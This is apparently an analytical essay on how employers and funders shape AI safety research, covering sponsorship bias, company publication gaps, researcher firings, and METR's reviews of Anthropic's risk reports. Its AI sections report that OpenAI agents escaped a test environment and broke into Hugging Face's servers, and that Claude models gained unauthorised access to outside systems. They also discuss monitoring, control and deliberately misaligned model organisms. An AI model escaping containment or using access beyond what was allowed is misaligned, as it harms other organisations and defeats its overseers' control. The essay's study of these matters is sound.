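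A later study shows that the views of two groups can differ widely even when only one group is paid by its organisation. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked 872 scientists and engineers at four national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group active in nuclear policy, how low doses of radiation affect cancer rates. Of the laboratory scientists, 70.2% thought that doses below some threshold have minimal effects, compared with 47.7% of the Union's members. Union members aren't paid to belong, so their answers probably depend more on who chooses to join and whom they talk to. Barke and colleagues expect selection, peer influence and perhaps organisational interests to produce such gaps, but their survey can't separate these causes.

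The two groups were more alike in their caution. Among the laboratory scientists, 53.1% thought regulators should assume that low doses are more dangerous than they themselves believed likely, as did 50.2% of the Union's members. Two groups can therefore differ in their risk estimates without one being more willing to take risks.

### Reviews of passive smoking

Survey answers may have little effect on what scientists publish. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, a 1998 paper by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined published conclusions instead. They found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

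The BMJ article reported that reviews with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88 is an odds ratio. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. For the industry-linked reviews, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. Dividing 14.5 by 88 gives odds of about 0.16 for the other reviews, which means that about 14% of them, or one in seven, found no harm.

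A risk ratio divides one percentage by the other. Here it is 94% ÷ 14%, so industry-linked reviews were roughly seven times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times. Odds ratios and risk ratios are almost the same for rare events (2% against 1% gives an odds ratio of 2.02 and a risk ratio of 2), but they can be very different for common ones. If one more industry-linked review had found harm, the odds ratio would have dropped from 88 to about 57, while the risk ratio would hardly have changed.

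More than a third of 106 reviews on the health effects of tobacco smoke found no harm, compared with one in seven of those without industry ties. Selection could explain most of this difference. A tobacco company could look for scientists who already doubted the danger and pay them to write reviews, which would change the literature without changing anyone's mind. Readers had little chance to allow for this, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

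In at least one case, a company did more than choose an author. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces the history of a review article that Philip Morris funded. The company's executives feared that concern about children's health would strengthen the case for smoke-free homes and workplaces, and a Swiss subsidiary looked for "independent" consultants to write about second-hand smoke. The investigators compared two drafts of the review with the published version and read the executives' comments on the first draft. The review's conclusions about second-hand smoke changed between versions, which the choice of author alone would not explain.

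Outsiders rarely see drafts and comments like these. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is hard to prove an industry has captured a field. Proof requires either evidence of intent, which often comes from lawsuits, or knowledge of what the research would have looked like without the industry.

### How a sponsor can get a favourable result from honest data

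A Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. Part of the reason may be innocent, since companies have little incentive to pay for a large trial of a product that did badly in early tests. But several choices can tilt the results even if all the data are genuine.

A company can influence a trial's findings through its choice of comparator, the treatment that the new one is tested against. If it tests a painkiller against too low a dose of a rival drug, it may find a real difference that doesn't help doctors decide which drug to prescribe. The company can also choose which outcome to emphasize. If the painkiller does nothing and the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05, and the company can then build its article around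 that outcome.

Checking the data from any one trial won't reveal selective publication. If a company runs ten trials of a drug that is no better than the existing treatment, the new drug will come out slightly ahead in about five by luck. If the company publishes only those five, doctors will see only trials that favor the new drug.

Companies may also support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce convenient findings, as Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. Suppose 50 laboratories test chemicals for a month and find harm 10% of the time, while another 50 test them for two years and find harm 50% of the time. If each laboratory publishes one paper, 30% of the papers will report harm. If a sponsor's money lets each one-month laboratory publish four papers, the share falls to 18%, even though no scientist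 has changed a method or a conclusion. Selection is therefore a form of sponsorship bias, as well as an alternative to the idea that money changes scientists' minds.

According to a European Environment Agency chapter, the tobacco industry suppressed and criticised unwelcome research, tried to change the standards for scientific evidence, and took its own interpretations straight to the press and policymakers.

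### Which questions researchers study

Sponsors can affect the choice of questions as well as the answers. In a January 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers about social media published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received their money or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any link to industry.

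The 49% figure includes any paper with at least one author who had a tie, and the most common tie was a past collaboration. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, but a random group of four would have a 61% chance of including at least one who did. But public records miss many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors. So the true share of papers with ties is probably above 49%, but the share that a company influenced could be much lower.

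Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics by their reference lists. If companies had no preference among topics, about half the papers on each should have ties. The share was close to half for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines. They were rarer than expected in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what happens on it. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, even though the average platform paper received about twice as many citations.

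A social media company might well prefer scientists to study its users' mistakes rather than its product's design. That preference is a weaker explanation for the mental health result, because company ties were about as common in that research as in the whole sample, even though few topics are more awkward for these companies. Company support might still affect how researchers frame questions about mental health, but the study did not examine this.

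Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that industry funding redirects attention from products to users. Ties to industry may change what scientists want to study, or companies may support scientists whose priorities already suit them. It is also unclear whether ties help scientists become prominent or prominent scientists attract companies. Access to data may matter too, since academics could for years collect data from Twitter, now X, without a partnership. Only 1% of the authors had ties to X. If papers on platform dynamics relied on such data, few would have ties to industry, whatever the companies wanted.

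### What carries over to AI

These cases give some reason to expect that AI researchers' views are also linked to their employers. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values influence their views of risk, especially when they work at the limits of their expertise. In a shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe the differences in view between toxicologists with different employers as a natural result of scientific ambiguity, and long-run forecasts about AI are more ambiguous than the results of a rat study. Field's survey found almost no gap between industry researchers and academics, but it was too small to rule one out.

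Differences in researchers' views by employer would also be harder to interpret in AI. Epidemiologists could compare disease rates in people who did and did not live with smokers, so it is now clear that the industry-linked reviews were wrong. Uncertainty remains about low doses of radiation, but even there a National Academy of Sciences panel could conclude in 2005 that the balance of evidence was shifting away from a threshold and toward harm proportional to dose. Nobody can yet check a probability of extinction by 2100 in this way. If company researchers gave much lower estimates than academics, at least one group would be miscalibrated, but we could not tell from the gap which one.

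It is also less obvious which findings would serve an AI company's interests, whereas tobacco companies gained from only one answer. Low risk estimates may help an AI company avoid regulation, but warnings about powerful AI could also make its products seem more impressive. Safety charities depend on worried donors. Because people can point to some interest that would explain a gap between groups of researchers in either direction, a fair test would require predicting the direction before collecting the answers.

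Shorter-term claims are easier to test. Independent researchers can check whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a weapon, much as they can repeat a drug trial. Comparing company-funded and independent tests of the same safeguards would be close to what Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Randomly assigning safeguards to the two kinds of tester would be better still, because companies might otherwise choose to test the ones they expect to work.

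Selection can mislead Mara's readers even if it gives her no reason to doubt her own view. With her company's money, she may be able to publish several papers in the time it takes Joel to find funding for one. Anyone who judged the two agendas by the number of papers would then overestimate how many researchers had independently concluded that hers was more promising.

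## What AI companies publish and what their safety researchers can say

Counting papers is an even less reliable way to compare safety agendas when companies choose which papers to publish. An AI company also decides what its researchers work on and has some influence over what they say in public. Any of these could make company researchers seem to agree with their employer more than they do.

### Which topics companies and universities publish on

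*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers used a language model to help pick out the 1,178 papers, of 9,439, that dealt with safety or reliability and sort them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. They split the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half for OpenAI.

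Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' research.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight topics that matter once people are using a product. The topics included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended). The last two columns of the table divide the counts by each group's total output on generative AI.

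| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
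| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks of this kind. Only 4% of company papers covered any of these topics, but only 6% of the universities' papers did. As a share of their output, the companies published much less than the universities on medicine and misinformation, twice as much on hallucinations, and about the same on persuasion and audits.

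Commercial incentives fit part of this pattern. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is easier to sell, while a study of how it spreads misinformation could embarrass the company that made it. But companies seem to have just as much reason to avoid research on persuasion and audits, where there is no gap. The gap in medicine may exist because the search terms included "hospital" and "clinician" and several of the universities have medical schools.

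Strauss and colleagues think that worries about existential risk also steered the companies towards studying models before release. A count of alignment papers can't separate this explanation from commercial incentives, because a manager who wants a helpful chatbot and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could both want to know how to make a model follow instructions.

### Citations and insularity

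Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's averaged 278. These averages can depend on very few papers. One OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but the data contained only an earlier version with no citations. Including the missing citations would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%. Citations also don't imply agreement, because a researcher who tests a company's model will usually cite the paper that describes it, whatever they think of the company.

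Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with none.

They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funders, but the threshold for "high" was different for each group. It was the group's h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. The h-index was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 others, so 12% of the first group had at least 570 citations and 4% of the second had at least 893. These percentages are little help in judging which group was cited more.

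The medians are a fairer comparison, but companies may fund groups that were already successful. Papers by a company's own staff may also acknowledge no funder and so count as unfunded. And the type of funding explains only 1.8% of the variance between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas reported 13.3% because they found a correlation of 0.133 and didn't square it.

Their evidence that industry-funded research is insular is weaker still. The share of citations that industry-funded papers gave to other industry-funded papers was only two percentage points above the average. Papers with other funders and papers with no funder both favoured their own group more strongly, so these figures don't show a closed circle of company-funded researchers in AI safety.

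### Work that companies do not publish

Unpublished work is the largest gap in any count of papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Describing a company's defences may help attackers. Researchers may also not want the trouble of writing a paper.

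Companies have more reason to withhold research on some safety agendas than on others. Suppose a company completes 100 projects on defending its models against attack and publishes ten, and completes 20 on interpretability and publishes 15. Interpretability would make up 60% of its published projects, even though the company completed five times as many projects on defence.

Something similar may explain why Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what models produce. They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, so their totals may miss some published company research on persuasion or misuse. They found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the company may have held back results for competitive reasons or that its staff may have moved from research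 to products.

### A forecast based on incentives

Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which agendas the companies would neglect. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted these into types of research and asked whether each type would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

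The most common type of safety research was on human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique began as safety research but also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if nobody there worried about safety.

In research on model organisms, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, for instance by deceiving people, so that they can study the behaviour and test remedies. A company that publishes such work may alarm its customers and give regulators a reason to act. If one of its products later causes harm, a court could also use the research as evidence that the company knew about the danger and was negligent.

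The table gives the number of papers of each type, the main incentive or obstacle, and the forecast.

| Type of research | Papers | Incentive or obstacle | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful | Stay common |
| Interpretability | 19 | May help in building better models and explaining their decisions | Stay common |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows high-stakes uses | Stay common |
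| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them | Stay common |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Remedies may make AI agents less useful | Grow |
| Honesty | 3 | Reliable answers are worth more | Grow |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and misuse | Grow |
| AI control | 0 | Little benefit, but no particular obstacle | Grow if outsiders show promise |
| Safety by design, such as systems with proofs of safety | 2 | Any benefit is distant | Neglected |
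| Model organisms | 1 | Could invite alarm, regulation and lawsuits | Neglected |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Unclear who is to blame for a failure | Neglected |

Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, although the founders of all three companies had said that reducing AI risk was an important motive. This makes their forecast a useful test of whether those values affect research. If an agenda that offers a company little commercial benefit grows anyway, the researchers' beliefs may be the reason.

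Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2025 and 2026, so the forecast can't be scored properly. Individual documents can show that a company pursues an agenda, but not what share of its research goes to it. One of the most useful documents is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), because it shows which research the company relies on when it argues that the risk from its models is low.

The prediction about AI control looks right. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on this approach, but Anthropic's report has a long appendix on how the company monitors its models' work and blocks dangerous actions. The absence of safety by design also fits the forecast. None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that a proof or a new kind of system makes its models safe.

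The prediction about model organisms looks less successful. Anthropic cites its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which appear to be much the same as model organisms, as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it against their company's interests.

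But the company's interests may have changed. Once a company has to argue publicly that its models are safe enough, experiments with misbehaving models help it make the case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. A defender of the incentive explanation could say that Delaney and colleagues were right to look at incentives and only failed to foresee how they would change. That is plausible, but an explanation deserves less credit if people adjusted it after seeing the result.

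Incentives to study interacting AI systems have probably changed too. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect such failures because it would be hard to tell whose system was at fault, but in this case every agent belonged to OpenAI. The incident gives companies a strong reason to study groups of their own agents, and a weaker one to study how those agents interact with another company's.

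### What employees can say

AI companies usually own their researchers' work and can decide whether to release it. Even academics who work with a company often need its approval to publish, according to Strauss and colleagues.

Many employees also own shares in the company. A researcher whose savings are mostly in those shares stands to lose money if their warnings lower the company's value. People can keep shares after they leave, so a former employee may still have this conflict. The value of employees' shares may soon be easier to see at Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

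OpenAI could once use equity to restrict more directly what people said. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would drop the terms and release former employees from them.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

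The researchers disputed this in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an AI evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

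Both accounts could be partly true. A company can adopt a rule about sensitive information in good faith, and the rule can still fall hardest on safety researchers because their work involves telling outsiders about problems. Outsiders would learn more from how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by people in other jobs, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would allow this comparison. If a product manager got a warning for sharing equally sensitive material, the researchers' account would look stronger.

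Whichever account is correct, employees who believe that a colleague lost their job for talking to an evaluator will be more careful. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. The dismissals also removed three people who were willing to criticise the company, so OpenAI's remaining researchers may sound more content on average even if none of them has changed their mind.

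### Whether employers change beliefs or only speech

Some company researchers say alarming things in public while still employed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one example, which came after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The figure is at least twice the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The example shows that someone can work for an AI company, believe the risk is high and say so publicly. It doesn't show what company researchers typically think, particularly since journalists are more likely to report a high number than a low one.

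What researchers say after leaving an AI company is limited evidence of how working there affected their views. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person. Without a record of Benton's earlier views, such as dated private forecasts, outsiders can't tell whether these beliefs prompted the move or whether leaving only made them easier to voice. People who resign in protest are also poor evidence about colleagues who stay.

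An employer could also affect what a researcher thinks should be done about AI risk without changing their estimate of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company at the frontier can show how to build AI responsibly and so raise standards across the industry. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would look the same in a survey of risk estimates, but one who accepts Amodei's argument has a reason to work at Anthropic, while one who rejects it may think the company is making things worse.

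The argument's convenience for Anthropic doesn't make it wrong. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists steps that he says cost the company money and improved safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A company that cared only about profit would probably not have taken them all. The steps are weaker evidence that Anthropic's researchers judge the risks accurately, because sincere people can still be too optimistic about the company they work for.

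### Two judgements of the same risk

Comparing how insiders and outsiders judge the same question is a better way to look for an employer's influence. In its August report, Anthropic assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their operators' wishes. It rates this risk as low for models that existed on July 15, 2026. The previous report rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

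Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same question for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

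Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, but for different reasons. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

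Two people can agree about the risk from this year's models but disagree tenfold about next year's if they have different reasons for their estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is inclined to do so and gets past the safeguards. In an invented example, an insider gives these conditions probabilities of 10%, 10% and 20%, each assuming the ones before it, and an outsider gives them 1%, 50% and 40%. Both estimate the overall risk at 0.2%. If the next model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the insider's estimate rises to 2% and the outsider's to 20%.

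METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI could speed up research and development to a catastrophic degree. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR had much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

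In each case the outsiders were less satisfied with the evidence than the company was. Incentives could explain this, since Anthropic benefits commercially if its own evidence seems sufficient. Selection could also explain it, because METR's job is to look for weaknesses in such arguments, and it attracts people like Benton who think companies do too little about safety. But METR also has an incentive to be lenient, since it needs companies to keep giving it access. Delaney and colleagues had warned that paid outside evaluators might design easier tests to win more work, though METR's criticisms of Anthropic show little sign of such leniency.

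### What insiders can see

Company researchers may also be right more often because they know more. They can study models before anyone outside the company has used them. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Company researchers can also search records on a scale that outsiders can't match without the company's help.

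Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

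An outsider without those transcripts could only have guessed how common such incidents were. Anthropic also published the unflattering result. But having the data did not guarantee that insiders would find every incident. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth one, and its staff came across the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

Giving outsiders the same data can help distinguish the effects of what people know from the effects of who employs them. If METR's staff saw what Anthropic's researchers see and came to share their confidence, the earlier disagreement was probably about information. If they remained less confident, the disagreement would be better explained by differences in incentives, training or temperament. The November assessments came closer to this equal access than the October review did, but they concerned automated research, not misalignment,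 so they can't show whether more access would have changed the October reviewers' minds.

Inside information doesn't always settle a question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. If Mara worked at Anthropic, she might be able to read that evidence and argue with METR about what it means, and Joel would have to decide which of them to trust.

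## How grants and career structures steer the choice of research topic

Researchers like Joel, who work outside the AI companies, usually depend on grants. A funder can influence their research by choosing which topics to pay for, even though it doesn't employ them or approve their papers. The best evidence on how well this works comes from biomedicine, where economists have detailed records of who applied for which grants and what the applicants later published.

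### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes offers grants for research on a topic it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Myers compared the wording of each offer with scientists' earlier abstracts, then looked at who applied. If scientists often applied for generous grants on unfamiliar topics, it would take little money to get them to change topics.

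Getting scientists to change topic turned out to be expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which estimates that moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. Myers calls a move of this size "a qualitatively small difference". The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach.

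The similarity of a grant offer to researchers' past work affected whether they applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

The million-dollar figure is inferred from who applied rather than stated by any scientist. The NIH also doesn't set its offers at random. If it offers more for unappealing topics, scientists will seem less responsive to money than they are, and the estimate will be too high.

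Many scientists went back to their earlier interests when the grant ended, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Perhaps they weren't convinced that the new topic was more worthwhile, or perhaps nobody offered to keep paying for it.

If AI researchers are similar, a call for work on interpretability will mostly attract people who already do something close to it, and is unlikely to convert those who work on something else. Newcomers should be cheaper to steer because they have less past work to abandon, and many fellowship applicants are open to more than one agenda. A funder that wants to change the field may therefore achieve more per dollar by funding people's first two years than by trying to redirect professors.

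### Who enters a field after its leading scientist dies

Leading scientists can also affect which topics others choose. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published and matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. They estimated the effect of a death by comparing how the two sets changed.

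After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output did not fall. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more papers in the least-cited quarter.

Most of the new authors were established scientists from other fields rather than the star's existing rivals in the subfield. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on ideas from outside it, and often cited none of its existing literature.

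Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders entered mainly where the star had been especially accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist had deterred them. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or held positions with control over funding or publication. This part of the evidence is weaker, because close-knit subfields may differ from others in ways that also affect who enters.

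"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?", by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that life-science subfields changed direction after a prominent researcher died. The change came from different people publishing, and the study doesn't show that researchers already in those subfields changed their minds. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where scientists collaborate differently, and AI safety, with its company teams and blog posts, is one of those. Still, their findings are a reason not to treat a lack of challengers as agreement, because researchers who doubt a prominent person's agenda may work on something else.

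### Why researchers choose safe topics

A researcher's career depends on publishing regularly, which makes risky topics unattractive. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) measured how often researchers took such risks by recording which chemicals appeared together in nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals repeated a known link, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

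Riskier papers received more citations on average. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.4 citations, compared with 11.0 for papers with a new link and 12.9 for papers with a new chemical. But risky projects are more likely to produce no paper. If 80% of safe projects lead to a paper, then at least 61% of projects on new links and 52% of those on new chemicals must do so to match the safe projects in citations per attempt.

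Foster and colleagues conclude that risky projects probably fail too often for the extra citations to make up for the risk. This is plausible, but they could not observe failed projects, so they had to guess the success rate, which is the most important number in their argument. They suggest that scientists take risks partly in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had published more risky work, though looking at prizewinners leaves out the scientists whose risky projects failed.

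Job security may affect how much risk researchers will take. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and randomly varied the grant's features. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made researchers less concerned with speed.

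Researchers at AI safety non-profits don't have tenure. Evaluating a new model usually produces a publishable result whatever the model does, while two years of work on alignment theory may produce nothing. A junior researcher on a one-year grant therefore has a reason to choose evaluations even if they believe theory matters more. Their publications would then be misleading evidence of what they believe.

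### Who pays for AI safety research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders and estimates how much each gives to AI safety. Manifund, itself a small funder, calls many of the figures best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
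| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% of the 2026 total. Its share is falling because other funders are growing even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for the narrower category of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

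AI safety funding depends more heavily on a few donors than the number of funders suggests. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The non-profit FAR.AI named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But a grant record copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site compiled by AI, lists $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, which would be most of the total.

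Governments pay for safety research too. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as philanthropic funders. There is no public breakdown of their contributions, so grantees can't tell how much of the money came from AI companies.

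Company money also reaches the field through the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation provided none of the listed funding in 2025 and is expected to provide 13% of it in 2026, although by November it had not published its list of grants. The totals leave out what companies spend on their own safety staff, which could be large. Arb Research guesses that 500 or more people work on iterative alignment. If each cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), together they would cost at least $250 million a year.

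### How a funder's list of topics decides which agendas pay

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Eligible subjects included technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. A lawyer could apply for money to study who is liable if an AI system helps someone build a weapon, but a researcher proposing even an excellent audit of hiring software could not expect funding, because unfair hiring is not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

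He could try to rewrite his proposal. Companies might lose control of advanced AI for some of the same reasons that they fail to notice discrimination in hiring software, and a proposal about those reasons might be eligible. His abstracts would then start to sound like AI safety while his research stayed almost the same. Researchers who classify papers by keywords, as Roytburg and Miller did, could mistake the new wording for a new topic.

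Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas, with more available if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki. By Myers's estimate, $40 million would get about 40 established biomedical scientists to change topic slightly for one year. Unless AI researchers will change topic for much less money, the call must have worked mainly by supporting people who already wanted to study the listed areas.

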